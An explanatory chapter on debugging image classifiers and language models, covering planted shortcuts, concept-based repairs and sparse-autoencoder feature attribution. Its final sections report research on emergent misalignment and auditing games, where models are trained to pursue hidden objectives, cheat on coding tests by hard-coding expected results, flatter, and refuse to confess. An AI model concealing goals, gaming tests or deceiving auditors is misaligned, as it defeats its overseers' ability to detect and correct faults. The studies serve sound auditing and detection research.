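Longer lists of concepts don't always account for more of the output, though they should. When Kumar and Ahuja let each method find more concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE gained little or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

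In a bottleneck model, a very long list of concepts can make accuracy meaningless as a test of those concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a network that passes on $d$ numbers, which a random matrix $W_C$ turns into $d$ "concepts". If $W$ is the original final layer, the new one can be $W_F = W W_C^{-1}$, which undoes the random step and reproduces every output exactly, whatever the concepts are named. Some researchers therefore compare models at about five effective concepts per prediction. By that measure, Shi and colleagues' own model averaged 71.1% accuracy over four image datasets, 2.5 points more than the best earlier model.

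A list of five concepts is well under the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend for readers, but it may leave out the concepts that decide a close case. Suppose the network flags a harmless mole with log-odds of 0.3. The five concepts with the largest contributions add up to −0.4, and 195 concepts with small contributions add up to 0.7. Someone who reads only the five would expect the network to classify the mole as harmless.

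The engineer can keep the list short and add one line for everything else, which is 0.7 in this case. If that value is small on both the false alarms and ordinary photographs, the short list is probably good enough for the repair. If it is large on the false alarms, she can look for what the few dozen photographs with the largest values have in common.

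## Finding and repairing a fault in an image classifier

An engineer who searches the misjudged photographs for a shared feature will find the fault only if she recognizes that feature. She might overlook rulers because they are so common in medical photographs. To find out how often people miss such faults, researchers have planted faults in models and asked people to judge the models using explanations.

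### Do people notice a planted fault?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut. Its saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds.

In a separate test, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, so the two models were rated equally with the third kind. People rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because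 they could see that its predictions were wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut is often harder to catch this way, because its predictions are right as long as the shortcut works.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, extended the test to concept activation vectors. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand x-rays, knee x-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they took images that the model did not assign to that class and added the signal:

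$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{images that move to the planted class when the signal is added}}{\text{images tested}}.$$

They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

TCAV revealed the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts. It did poorly at revealing reliance on the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. With so few concepts, this doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but they would have given an engineer no reason to suspect a tag.

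Saliency maps also raised false alarms. The researchers added the tag to images and made saliency maps for models that ignored it. The similarity between these maps and one that marked only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. TCAV did not raise this false alarm, but concept methods can raise others, as the linear probe did in Rane and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

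| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that received a warning and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. The warning also lowered that group's rating of the sound model from 4 to 3, but it did the same for people who saw no explanation, so TCAV was probably not the cause.

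*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown. More recent work tries to avoid the problem by having the method, rather than the engineer, propose which signals to suspect.

### Finding suspects without a guess

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe a search that covers every neuron in a layer:

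1. For each neuron, collect the image patches that activate it most, normally 30.
2. Use a model such as CLIP, which converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to convert each patch. Average the results.
3. Write down the concepts the network should use and any known shortcuts, and measure how closely each neuron's average matches them.
4. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to predictions of the class, and inspect the important neurons that match nothing on the lists.

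Unexpected causes turn up in step 4. For the class "ox" in an ImageNet network, the researchers listed body parts, breeds, farm work and landscapes. Among the neurons that matched none of these concepts, they found one each for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear in the ox photographs.

They then tested the suspected objects in generated pictures that contained no ox. When a picture included only a person, a palm tree or a cart, the "ox" score separated it from real ox photographs almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98). With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five classes for more than half of the pictures. An engineer who tests each object separately could therefore miss a fault that appears only when the objects occur together.

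The search relies on the examples that activate each neuron most strongly, which can be misleading. It can also leave many neurons without a good match. This happened in VGG-16, an older network, because many of its neurons responded to several unrelated things.

Another approach is to group photographs by how the model reached its prediction and look for unusual groups. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tried this on a skin-lesion classifier. When they grouped saliency maps, they found the black circle that a microscope leaves around a picture, which is always in the same place, but not rulers, which can lie anywhere. They found both when they grouped photographs by the importance of units inside the network.

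A shortcut that the model uses for most of a class may not look unusual. For instance, a timestamp planted in pictures of the gut did not clearly stand out as an outlier concept. For such cases, the researchers suggest describing the typical ways the model reaches each class and inspecting those too. They found every artefact they considered with at least one method, which is more encouraging than the 2022 results. But they knew what they had planted, and someone still has to recognize that a group of photographs shows a shortcut.

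It helps to use more than one method. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) studied a model that estimates children's ages from hand x-rays. By inspecting the model's concepts, they found that it used the letter "L", which radiologists place beside the left hand. The x-rays are scaled so that all hands are about the same size, which makes the letter look larger beside a small child's hand. Grouping the explanations did not reveal that the model used the letter.

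### From suspicion to repair: coloured plasters

In the ISIC archive, coloured plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions. A model that learns this may miss a melanoma because there is a plaster next to it. *Reveal to Revise* follows this fault through a VGG-16 classifier:

| Stage | Check | Result | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Inspect the model's concepts, and group photographs by explanation | A concept and a separate group both show plasters | Collect photographs with plasters |
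| Location | Train a CAV on them and map it back onto the photographs | The map picks out the plasters well enough to cut them out | Use the cut-outs as test material |
| Use by the model | Paste plasters into test photographs | Accuracy falls from 80.1% to 71.5% | Repair the model |
| Repair | Fine-tune with a penalty on sensitivity to plasters | 74.4% with plasters, 78.0% on the original photographs | Keep looking for a better repair |
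| Retest | Paste in rulers and skin markings as well | Both still lower accuracy | Repair these faults too |

The last column lists decisions an engineer could make from each result. The third stage matters most because it is the only one before the repair that shows how plasters affect accuracy. It may overstate the effect, since a pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion. Pasting in plain skin instead would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from covering the lesion.

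A CAV can also help find rulers that the annotators missed. Pahde and colleagues ranked photographs by $h \cdot a(x)$, where $h$ is the CAV and $a(x)$ the activations. The highest-ranked photographs among those labelled as having no ruler did contain rulers. An engineer should correct such labels before measuring the repair, or some of her "ruler-free" photographs will be affected by the fault.

#### A repair that looked successful

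Dreyer and colleagues worked on another VGG-16 trained on ISIC photographs. They found neurons for blue plasters, red skin and measuring scales, and removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer. They also tried retraining the model after removing photographs with artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts into others at random.

Both repairs improved accuracy on clean photographs, especially for melanomas, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. A team that ran only that test would probably have chosen to remove the neurons, which takes less work than retraining. But when the researchers added artefacts to clean photographs, they found that only retraining had greatly reduced the model's sensitivity to them. The model without the 40 neurons was almost as sensitive as before, and adding a red tint still cut its accuracy on non-melanomas by over 20%.

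The tint's effect also doesn't fit the explanation very well. The neuron analysis had suggested that the model used red skin as evidence against melanoma. If so, a red tint should have made the model more likely to classify non-melanomas correctly. The tint may have changed the colour of the lesion as well as the skin. An engineer should check the direction of an effect as well as its size, because a large effect in the wrong direction counts against the explanation.

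### Comparing repairs that use concept directions

*Reveal to Revise* compares several repairs. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) fine-tunes the model with a penalty for sensitivity to the pixels of the artefact. If $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the pixels, and $M$ is a mask that is 1 on the artefact and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is

$$\frac{|\nabla f| \cdot M}{\|\nabla f\|\,\|M\|}.$$

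One repair penalises the model during training if small changes to the artefact's pixels affect the score. Two others use the artefact's concept activation vector (CAV), the direction in the model's activations that represents the artefact. Augmentive ClArC (a-ClArC) adds this direction to the activations of every training photograph during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to ignore it. Projective ClArC (p-ClArC) needs no training and suppresses the direction whenever the model is used.

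The researchers tested these repairs on two artefacts, plasters and text that they had added to photographs in one class. Each cell gives accuracy on the original photographs, then accuracy with the artefact added.

| Repair | Plasters, VGG-16 | Planted text, VGG-16 | Planted text, ResNet-18 | Planted text, EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1%, 71.5% | 86.9%, 19.1% | 89.5%, 35.6% | 90.8%, 30.2% |
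| RRR | 78.0%, 74.4% | 85.4%, 32.4% | 84.8%, 75.7% | 89.8%, 65.9% |
| a-ClArC | 78.4%, 73.1% | 88.9%, 21.0% | 88.9%, 45.3% | 87.3%, 79.4% |
| p-ClArC | 80.3%, 73.0% | 85.4%, 19.1% | 89.1%, 34.4% | 90.5%, 29.8% |

Suppressing the direction after training helped a little with plasters and not at all with the text. RRR was the most consistent, although it often lost some accuracy on the original photographs. With plasters, it narrowed the gap between the two accuracies from 8.6 points to 3.6, but 2.1 points of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the originals, so the change in the gap alone overstates the improvement.

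A saliency map would have been a poor test of these repairs. In VGG-16, RRR cut the share of importance on the planted text from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy on images with the text only reached 32.4%. In EfficientNet-B0, a-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the text from 30.2% to 79.4%, although the share of importance on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%.

#### Why suppression can harm sound cases

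To suppress a direction $h$, p-ClArC changes the activations $a$ to

$$a' = a + \gamma h, \qquad \gamma = \frac{m - h \cdot a}{h \cdot h},$$

where $m$ is the average of $h \cdot a$ over photographs without the artefact. Every photograph then has the same value, $m$, along the direction.

Suppose the ruler CAV is $(0.8, 0.6)$, $m$ is 1, and the second activation also helps the model recognize irregular borders. A photograph with a very irregular border and no ruler has activations $(0.5, 2)$, so $h \cdot a = 1.6$ and $\gamma = -0.6$. The repair changes the activations to $(0.02, 1.64)$, which removes some of the evidence for an irregular border even though the photograph has no ruler.

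Reactive p-ClArC, a later variant, applies the change only when a condition holds, for instance when the CAV indicates that the artefact is present. Pahde and colleagues compared the two versions on models with planted artefacts:

| Photographs and artefact | Clean accuracy, always suppressed | Clean accuracy, reactive | Accuracy with the artefact, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, microscope circle | 82% | 87% | 60% |
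| Gut, timestamp | 83% | 97% | 92% |
| Chest x-rays, added brightness | 72% | 81% | 76% |

The reactive version avoids most of the harm to clean photographs, but it depends on detecting the artefact. On skin lesions, adding the circle still lowered accuracy by 27 points after the repair. Another variant, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV. It reached 86%, 97% and 82% on the clean photographs. It doesn't need a mask, so it also works for artefacts that have no definite location, such as brightness.

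### Worst-group accuracy as evidence of repair

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut because it works for most of the photographs. To expose it, an engineer can divide the test photographs into groups by class and by presence of the suspected cue, and report the lowest accuracy in any group:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{photographs in group } g}.$$

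Suppose the hospital tests two repairs for its ruler fault on 5,000 photographs, with these invented results:

| Group | Photographs | Before | Ruler unit suppressed | Retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ruler | 200 | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Harmless, no ruler | 3,800 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Melanoma, ruler | 100 | 94% | 91% | 84% |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 900 | 82% | 82% | 83% |
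| Average | 5,000 | 89.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Worst group | – | 60% | 70% | 83% |

Average accuracy rises by only 1.1 points after retraining, while accuracy on harmless moles with rulers rises by 30. Accuracy on melanomas with rulers falls to about the level for melanomas without rulers, because the model had been using the ruler to classify them correctly. A successful repair should cause this drop. The hospital still has to decide whether it can accept the ten extra missed melanomas or should reduce that number, perhaps by lowering the threshold at which the model raises an alarm.

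#### Removing concepts from a bottleneck model

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) compares repairs of concept bottleneck models by worst-group accuracy. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, mostly shows waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Six people looked through each model's concepts and marked those that seemed spurious for the task, such as "beach" or "forest". They knew to look for spurious concepts, which is the kind of warning that helped people in the 2022 study.

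The simplest repair is to delete the marked concepts. A second is to delete them and retrain on the same data. The researchers' own method, CBDebug, also changes the data:

1. Record how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts.
2. Make a copy of these records and shuffle the class labels, which breaks the link between background and class.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a combination of class and concept activations comes from the shuffled copy.
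4. Give each image the weight $u = \eta/(1-\eta)$.
5. Mix pictures of the marked concepts into images with low weights, without changing their class labels, and retrain.

If the original and shuffled sets are the same size, $u$ estimates $P(y)P(v)/P(y,v)$, where $y$ is the class and $v$ the background. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and 45% of all images show a waterbird on water. Those images get a weight of $0.25/0.45 = 0.56$. The 5% that show a waterbird on land get a weight of $0.25/0.05 = 5$. After weighting, the background no longer predicts the class.

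The table lists average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. PIP-Net learns its concepts as image patches, while the post-hoc model uses concepts with written names. MetaShift is another dataset in which the class correlates with the setting.

| Model and data | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then retrained | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 92.3%, 71.9% | 92.6%, 74.4% | 92.4%, 72.5% | 93.7%, 79.4% |
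| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 80.9%, 52.4% | 81.4%, 55.0% | 81.2%, 53.3% | 82.3%, 57.3% |
| Post-hoc, Waterbirds | 63.5%, 25.8% | 61.2%, 13.9% | 66.9%, 33.2% | 73.6%, 51.9% |
| Post-hoc, MetaShift | 92.9%, 84.5% | 89.0%, 73.9% | 93.1%, 84.4% | 93.4%, 89.3% |

Removing the background concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc model perform much worse on its worst group. The researchers suggest that the post-hoc model, which has only about 10–30 concepts compared with PIP-Net's 100–200, had relied on background concepts at the expense of useful ones, so removing them left it with little to use.

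CBDebug did best in all four rows, but its results varied a lot. For the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions. Weighting alone scored higher than the full method on this test, at 55.6%, so step 5 may not help that model.

In a second experiment, a language model marked the concepts. On CelebA, a set of portraits, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on who the model is for. On skin lesions, the AUC rose from 39.3% to 58.0%, which is still only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

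### When a repair fails

A repair can fail because the explanation was wrong, or because the explanation was right and the repair didn't remove the cause. The results after the repair often look the same in both cases, so the engineer needs a further check:

| Result after the repair | If the explanation was wrong | If it was right | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain in the affected group | The model never relied on the concept | Other units carry the same information | Add and remove the concept in photographs, and run the original model |
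| Loss on sound cases | The unit or direction stands for something useful | Useful information overlaps with the concept | Inspect the photographs that the model now gets wrong |
| The old errors shrink and new ones appear | The concept was only one of several causes | The training data reward another shortcut | Repeat the search for suspects on the repaired model |

Removing 40 neurons from the skin-lesion model is an example of the first row. The model still reacted to added artefacts afterwards, so it relied on something in those images, and deleting the labelled neurons had not stopped it from doing so. If the original model had not reacted to the artefacts, the engineer should have dropped the explanation.

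The drop from 97% to 83% on clean gut pictures illustrates the second row. The researchers had planted the timestamp, so it was a real shortcut, but always suppressing its direction damaged other information. Accuracy should fall for the group that the shortcut used to help, so a drop there is not necessarily a warning sign.

Enouen and Galhotra give an example of the third row. In the original post-hoc model, the five most important concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake", and those for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After removal and ordinary retraining, "water" entered the top five for waterbirds and "bamboo" entered the top five for landbirds. The people had correctly identified the background concepts, but the background still helped predict the labels in the training data, so the retrained model used other background concepts. After CBDebug, both lists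 contained only features of birds.

#### Telling a gain from luck

The affected group is often small. If a repaired model gets 40 of 50 photographs right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 67% to 89%. The engineer can compare the original and repaired models more precisely by running both on the same photographs and counting only those where the result changes. Suppose the repair corrects 30 of 200 photographs with rulers and introduces errors in 10 others. If the repair made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

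With many small groups, the lowest score will partly reflect chance, and the worst group may differ between the two models, so reporting every group's score is better than reporting only the lowest. Group scores also reveal reliance only on cues that someone has labelled. If the hospital divides its photographs by rulers but not by plasters, a repair could shift the model from relying on rulers to relying on plasters without changing any score in the table.

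### Tests to keep for later versions

Repairing one fault doesn't necessarily affect the others. Pahde and colleagues repaired three faults in the same VGG-16 in turn, using RRR, and repeated all the tests after each round:

| Repaired so far | Accuracy with skin markings | With plasters | With rulers | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 80.1% |
| Skin markings | 72.2% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
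| Skin markings and plasters | 72.3% | 74.6% | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| All three | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

Accuracy on images with rulers hardly changed until the round that targeted them. The researchers kept the earlier penalties in each round so that the model would not relearn an old shortcut. After all three rounds, each artefact still lowered accuracy by more than five points. Part of that drop may occur because the artefact covers the lesion.

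The hospital should run the same set of tests whenever it retrains the model, changes its training data or starts using a new camera:

- **Accuracy by group.** Keep a labelled set of photographs for each combination of diagnosis and known artefact. Compare every group with the previous version, and set the largest acceptable drop in advance.
- **Edited pairs.** Keep photographs with and without each artefact, along with the plain-skin controls. Calculate the spurious score for each artefact, and also the average change in the melanoma score, since a model can move closer to a wrong answer without reaching it.
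- **Combinations.** Include some photographs with several artefacts at once, because the "ox" fault was much clearer when the cues appeared together.
- **A new search for suspects.** The old neuron labels and CAVs may not apply to a retrained model. Repeat the search and add any confirmed fault to the other tests.
- **Fresh photographs.** Regularly label a new sample from the hospital's current work. If the team keeps choosing between versions on the same test set, the chosen version's score on it will gradually become too optimistic.

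## Finding and repairing a fault in a language model

A language model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. This makes its faults harder to identify than those of an image classifier, which gives one label per photograph, so its errors are easy to count. However, the engineer can compare the language model's good and bad answers to the same prompt.

### From bad answers to suspect features

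OpenAI has documented how it traced a language model's bad answers to a likely cause. Its researchers fine-tuned the model on inaccurate health information, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

In an earlier study of the effect, OpenAI examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. The researchers ranked the features by how much their activations rose after harmful fine-tuning, steered with the highest-ranked ones, and had a language model grade the answers. Several features represented characters that behave badly. One, the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined, and steering with it could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activations fell most. Several represented a helpful assistant,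 and steering linked them to good behaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out two weaknesses in this ranking. It needs a copy of the model from before the fault, and the features that change most may not cause the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) illustrates the second weakness. The researchers classified the features that had changed most by hand, and most had no apparent connection with alignment. Many detected single tokens or the structure of a conversation. The researchers picked about 30 features per model for steering.

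Dupre la Tour and Mossing's own method needs only the faulty model:

1. Find prompts that sometimes lead to a bad answer and sometimes to a good one, and sample one of each. They used 35 such pairs.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributed to the probability of each answer.
3. Subtract the estimate for the good answer from the one for the bad answer, average over the pairs, and keep the 100 features with the largest difference.
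4. Steer with each of these features and have GPT-5 grade the new answers.

Step 2 could use ablation, but their autoencoders typically have 2 million features, and each would need a separate run. They use a straight-line approximation instead. Let $a_t$ be the layer's activations at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ their average over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss, which is low when the model finds the answer likely. The attribution is

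$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big),$$

averaged over the prompt's tokens. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature's direction went back to its average value.

Two invented features show why the ranking can differ from one based on activations:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection above average | 2 | 10 |
| Slope of the loss, bad answer | −0.40 | −0.05 |
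| Slope of the loss, good answer | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Attribution, bad answer | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Attribution, good answer | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Difference | 1.00 | 0 |

Feature B is much more active, but it helps both answers equally, so it can't explain why the model chose the bad one.

The approximation fails when the slope changes between the average value and the actual one. If a feature has already pushed a probability close to its limit, the slope there is nearly zero, and the feature gets a low attribution even though removing it would matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also recommend using answers the model itself wrote, because the aim is to find what caused them.

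### What steering confirmed

The researchers got a first idea of each feature's meaning by listing the output tokens whose vectors lie closest to its direction. The tokens for the top 15 features included "outrage", "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral".

The researchers then suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and amplified it in a separate, well-behaved one. In both tests, the attribution ranking contained more features that could change the behaviour than the ranking by activation change did, and their average effect was larger. The researchers also plotted the typical range of effects for random features, which is the necessary control.

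In a second case, a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of answers, the attribution ranking again did better. The same feature ranked first in both cases. Amplifying it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, the largest effects of any candidate.

This feature also shows the difference between input and output labels. GPT-5 described the texts that most strongly activate the feature as long political arguments. When the researchers amplified the feature, GPT-5 described the resulting answers as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. An engineer who saw only the label "political argument" would probably have skipped it while looking for the cause of bad health advice.

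The experiments confirm that the feature's direction can produce both behaviours. They don't show that suppressing it is a safe repair, because the grades covered only the bad behaviour, not whether the model got worse in other ways. OpenAI's earlier study repaired the model by training it further on harmless examples, and a few hundred were enough to restore good behaviour.

A feature found in an already misaligned model might reflect the misalignment without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then intervening on them and comparing the results with matched random controls.

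### Removing features as a repair

Marks, Rager and colleagues tested feature removal as a repair in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell nurses from professors in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. Their method, SHIFT, doesn't need any data that separates the two:

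1. Use attribution to find the SAE features with the most effect on the classifier's output.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

The researchers tested the result on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

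| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing random features made almost no difference. After retraining, SHIFT came close to the classifier trained on balanced data, a much better result than removing neurons achieved in the skin-lesion model.

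The shortcut in this test was easier to find because the researchers knew it was gender, and gendered words are easy to recognize in a feature's top texts. In the hospital's message sorter, the shortcut might instead be a phrase that one clinic's booking system adds to every message, and a reader could easily mistake that phrase for a sign of urgency.

#### Removal as a score for autoencoders

SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turns this repair into an automatic test. For spurious correlation removal, a program trains a classifier on biased data, ablates the $n$ features that matter most to the unwanted cue, and computes

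$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Applied to the SHIFT results before retraining, the formula gives $26.6/31.1 = 0.86$.

Targeted probe perturbation does not need a biased dataset. The program trains one probe for each class, ablates the features that matter most to class $i$, and measures every probe again. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of probe $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the ablation for class $i$,

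$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

Suppose removing the features for a class lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 25 points and that of the other probes by 2 points on average. The score is then 0.23. A score near zero means that the removal either had little effect or lowered the accuracy of all the probes about equally.

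Both scores depend on $n$, so an engineer should compare autoencoders at several values of $n$. The scores measure how cleanly an autoencoder separates concepts. A high score doesn't show that the features' labels are right, because a program can choose the features without reading the labels. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders and found that gains on the usual measures, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably improve results on practical tasks like these.

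### Blind tests with planted faults

The SHIFT researchers knew which fault they were looking for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 to test whether people can find an unknown fault. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams who knew nothing about it to investigate.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted the fault. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide why.

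Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective. Because the teams with interpretability tools also had the training data, the game can't show how much the tools contributed.

A later experiment with automated auditors suggests that the SAE's training data mattered a great deal. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model but failed with one trained on other text. In that experiment, the SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search the model's training data.

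#### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a larger scale. They planted one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden loyalty to one country, in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess to the behaviour, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models.

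The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it also had one extra tool. In each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
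| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's text. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned the results to the agent. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

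On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, five tools that use activations raised the average success rate to 46.9%, from 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model overall, but they helped in some cases. For example, the chat-only agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. An SAE raised this to eight, and two of the prompting tools each raised it to 15.

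#### Why a useful tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by checking whether the output contained evidence about the behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to help the agent, and the researchers found three reasons:

- **Too little use.** Agents never called the plain text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.
- **Distraction.** Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the chat-only agent, and in half of those runs they used the questions to test ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have.
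- **No step from clue to hypothesis.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the format of programming contests, but agents went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

A more capable agent or an experienced engineer might do better. The planted behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than faults that arise in ordinary training. Still, a hospital that wants to buy such a tool should have its own engineers try it on a model with a planted fault, and compare their results with those of colleagues who don't have the tool.

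### The plain methods to beat

The AuditBench results add to a wider case against sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported on their attempts to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations performed almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few SAE features did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

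In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, such as few examples, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares ways of steering a model's answers towards a concept. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford University website, cites AxBench's finding that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed poorly against even simple baselines. It also mentions a broader criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

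SAE steering had performed poorly partly because of the features chosen. Arad and colleagues found that it became two to three times as effective when they kept only features with high output scores, making it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. This answers some of the criticism from AxBench, but prompting is still easier and needs no access to activations.

The strongest argument for using SAEs in debugging is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought of, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. SAEs should therefore be compared with other ways of finding an unknown fault, and in AuditBench varied prompts did better. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods could match SAEs at revealing spurious correlations and bad labels in a dataset.

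#### Reading the transcript

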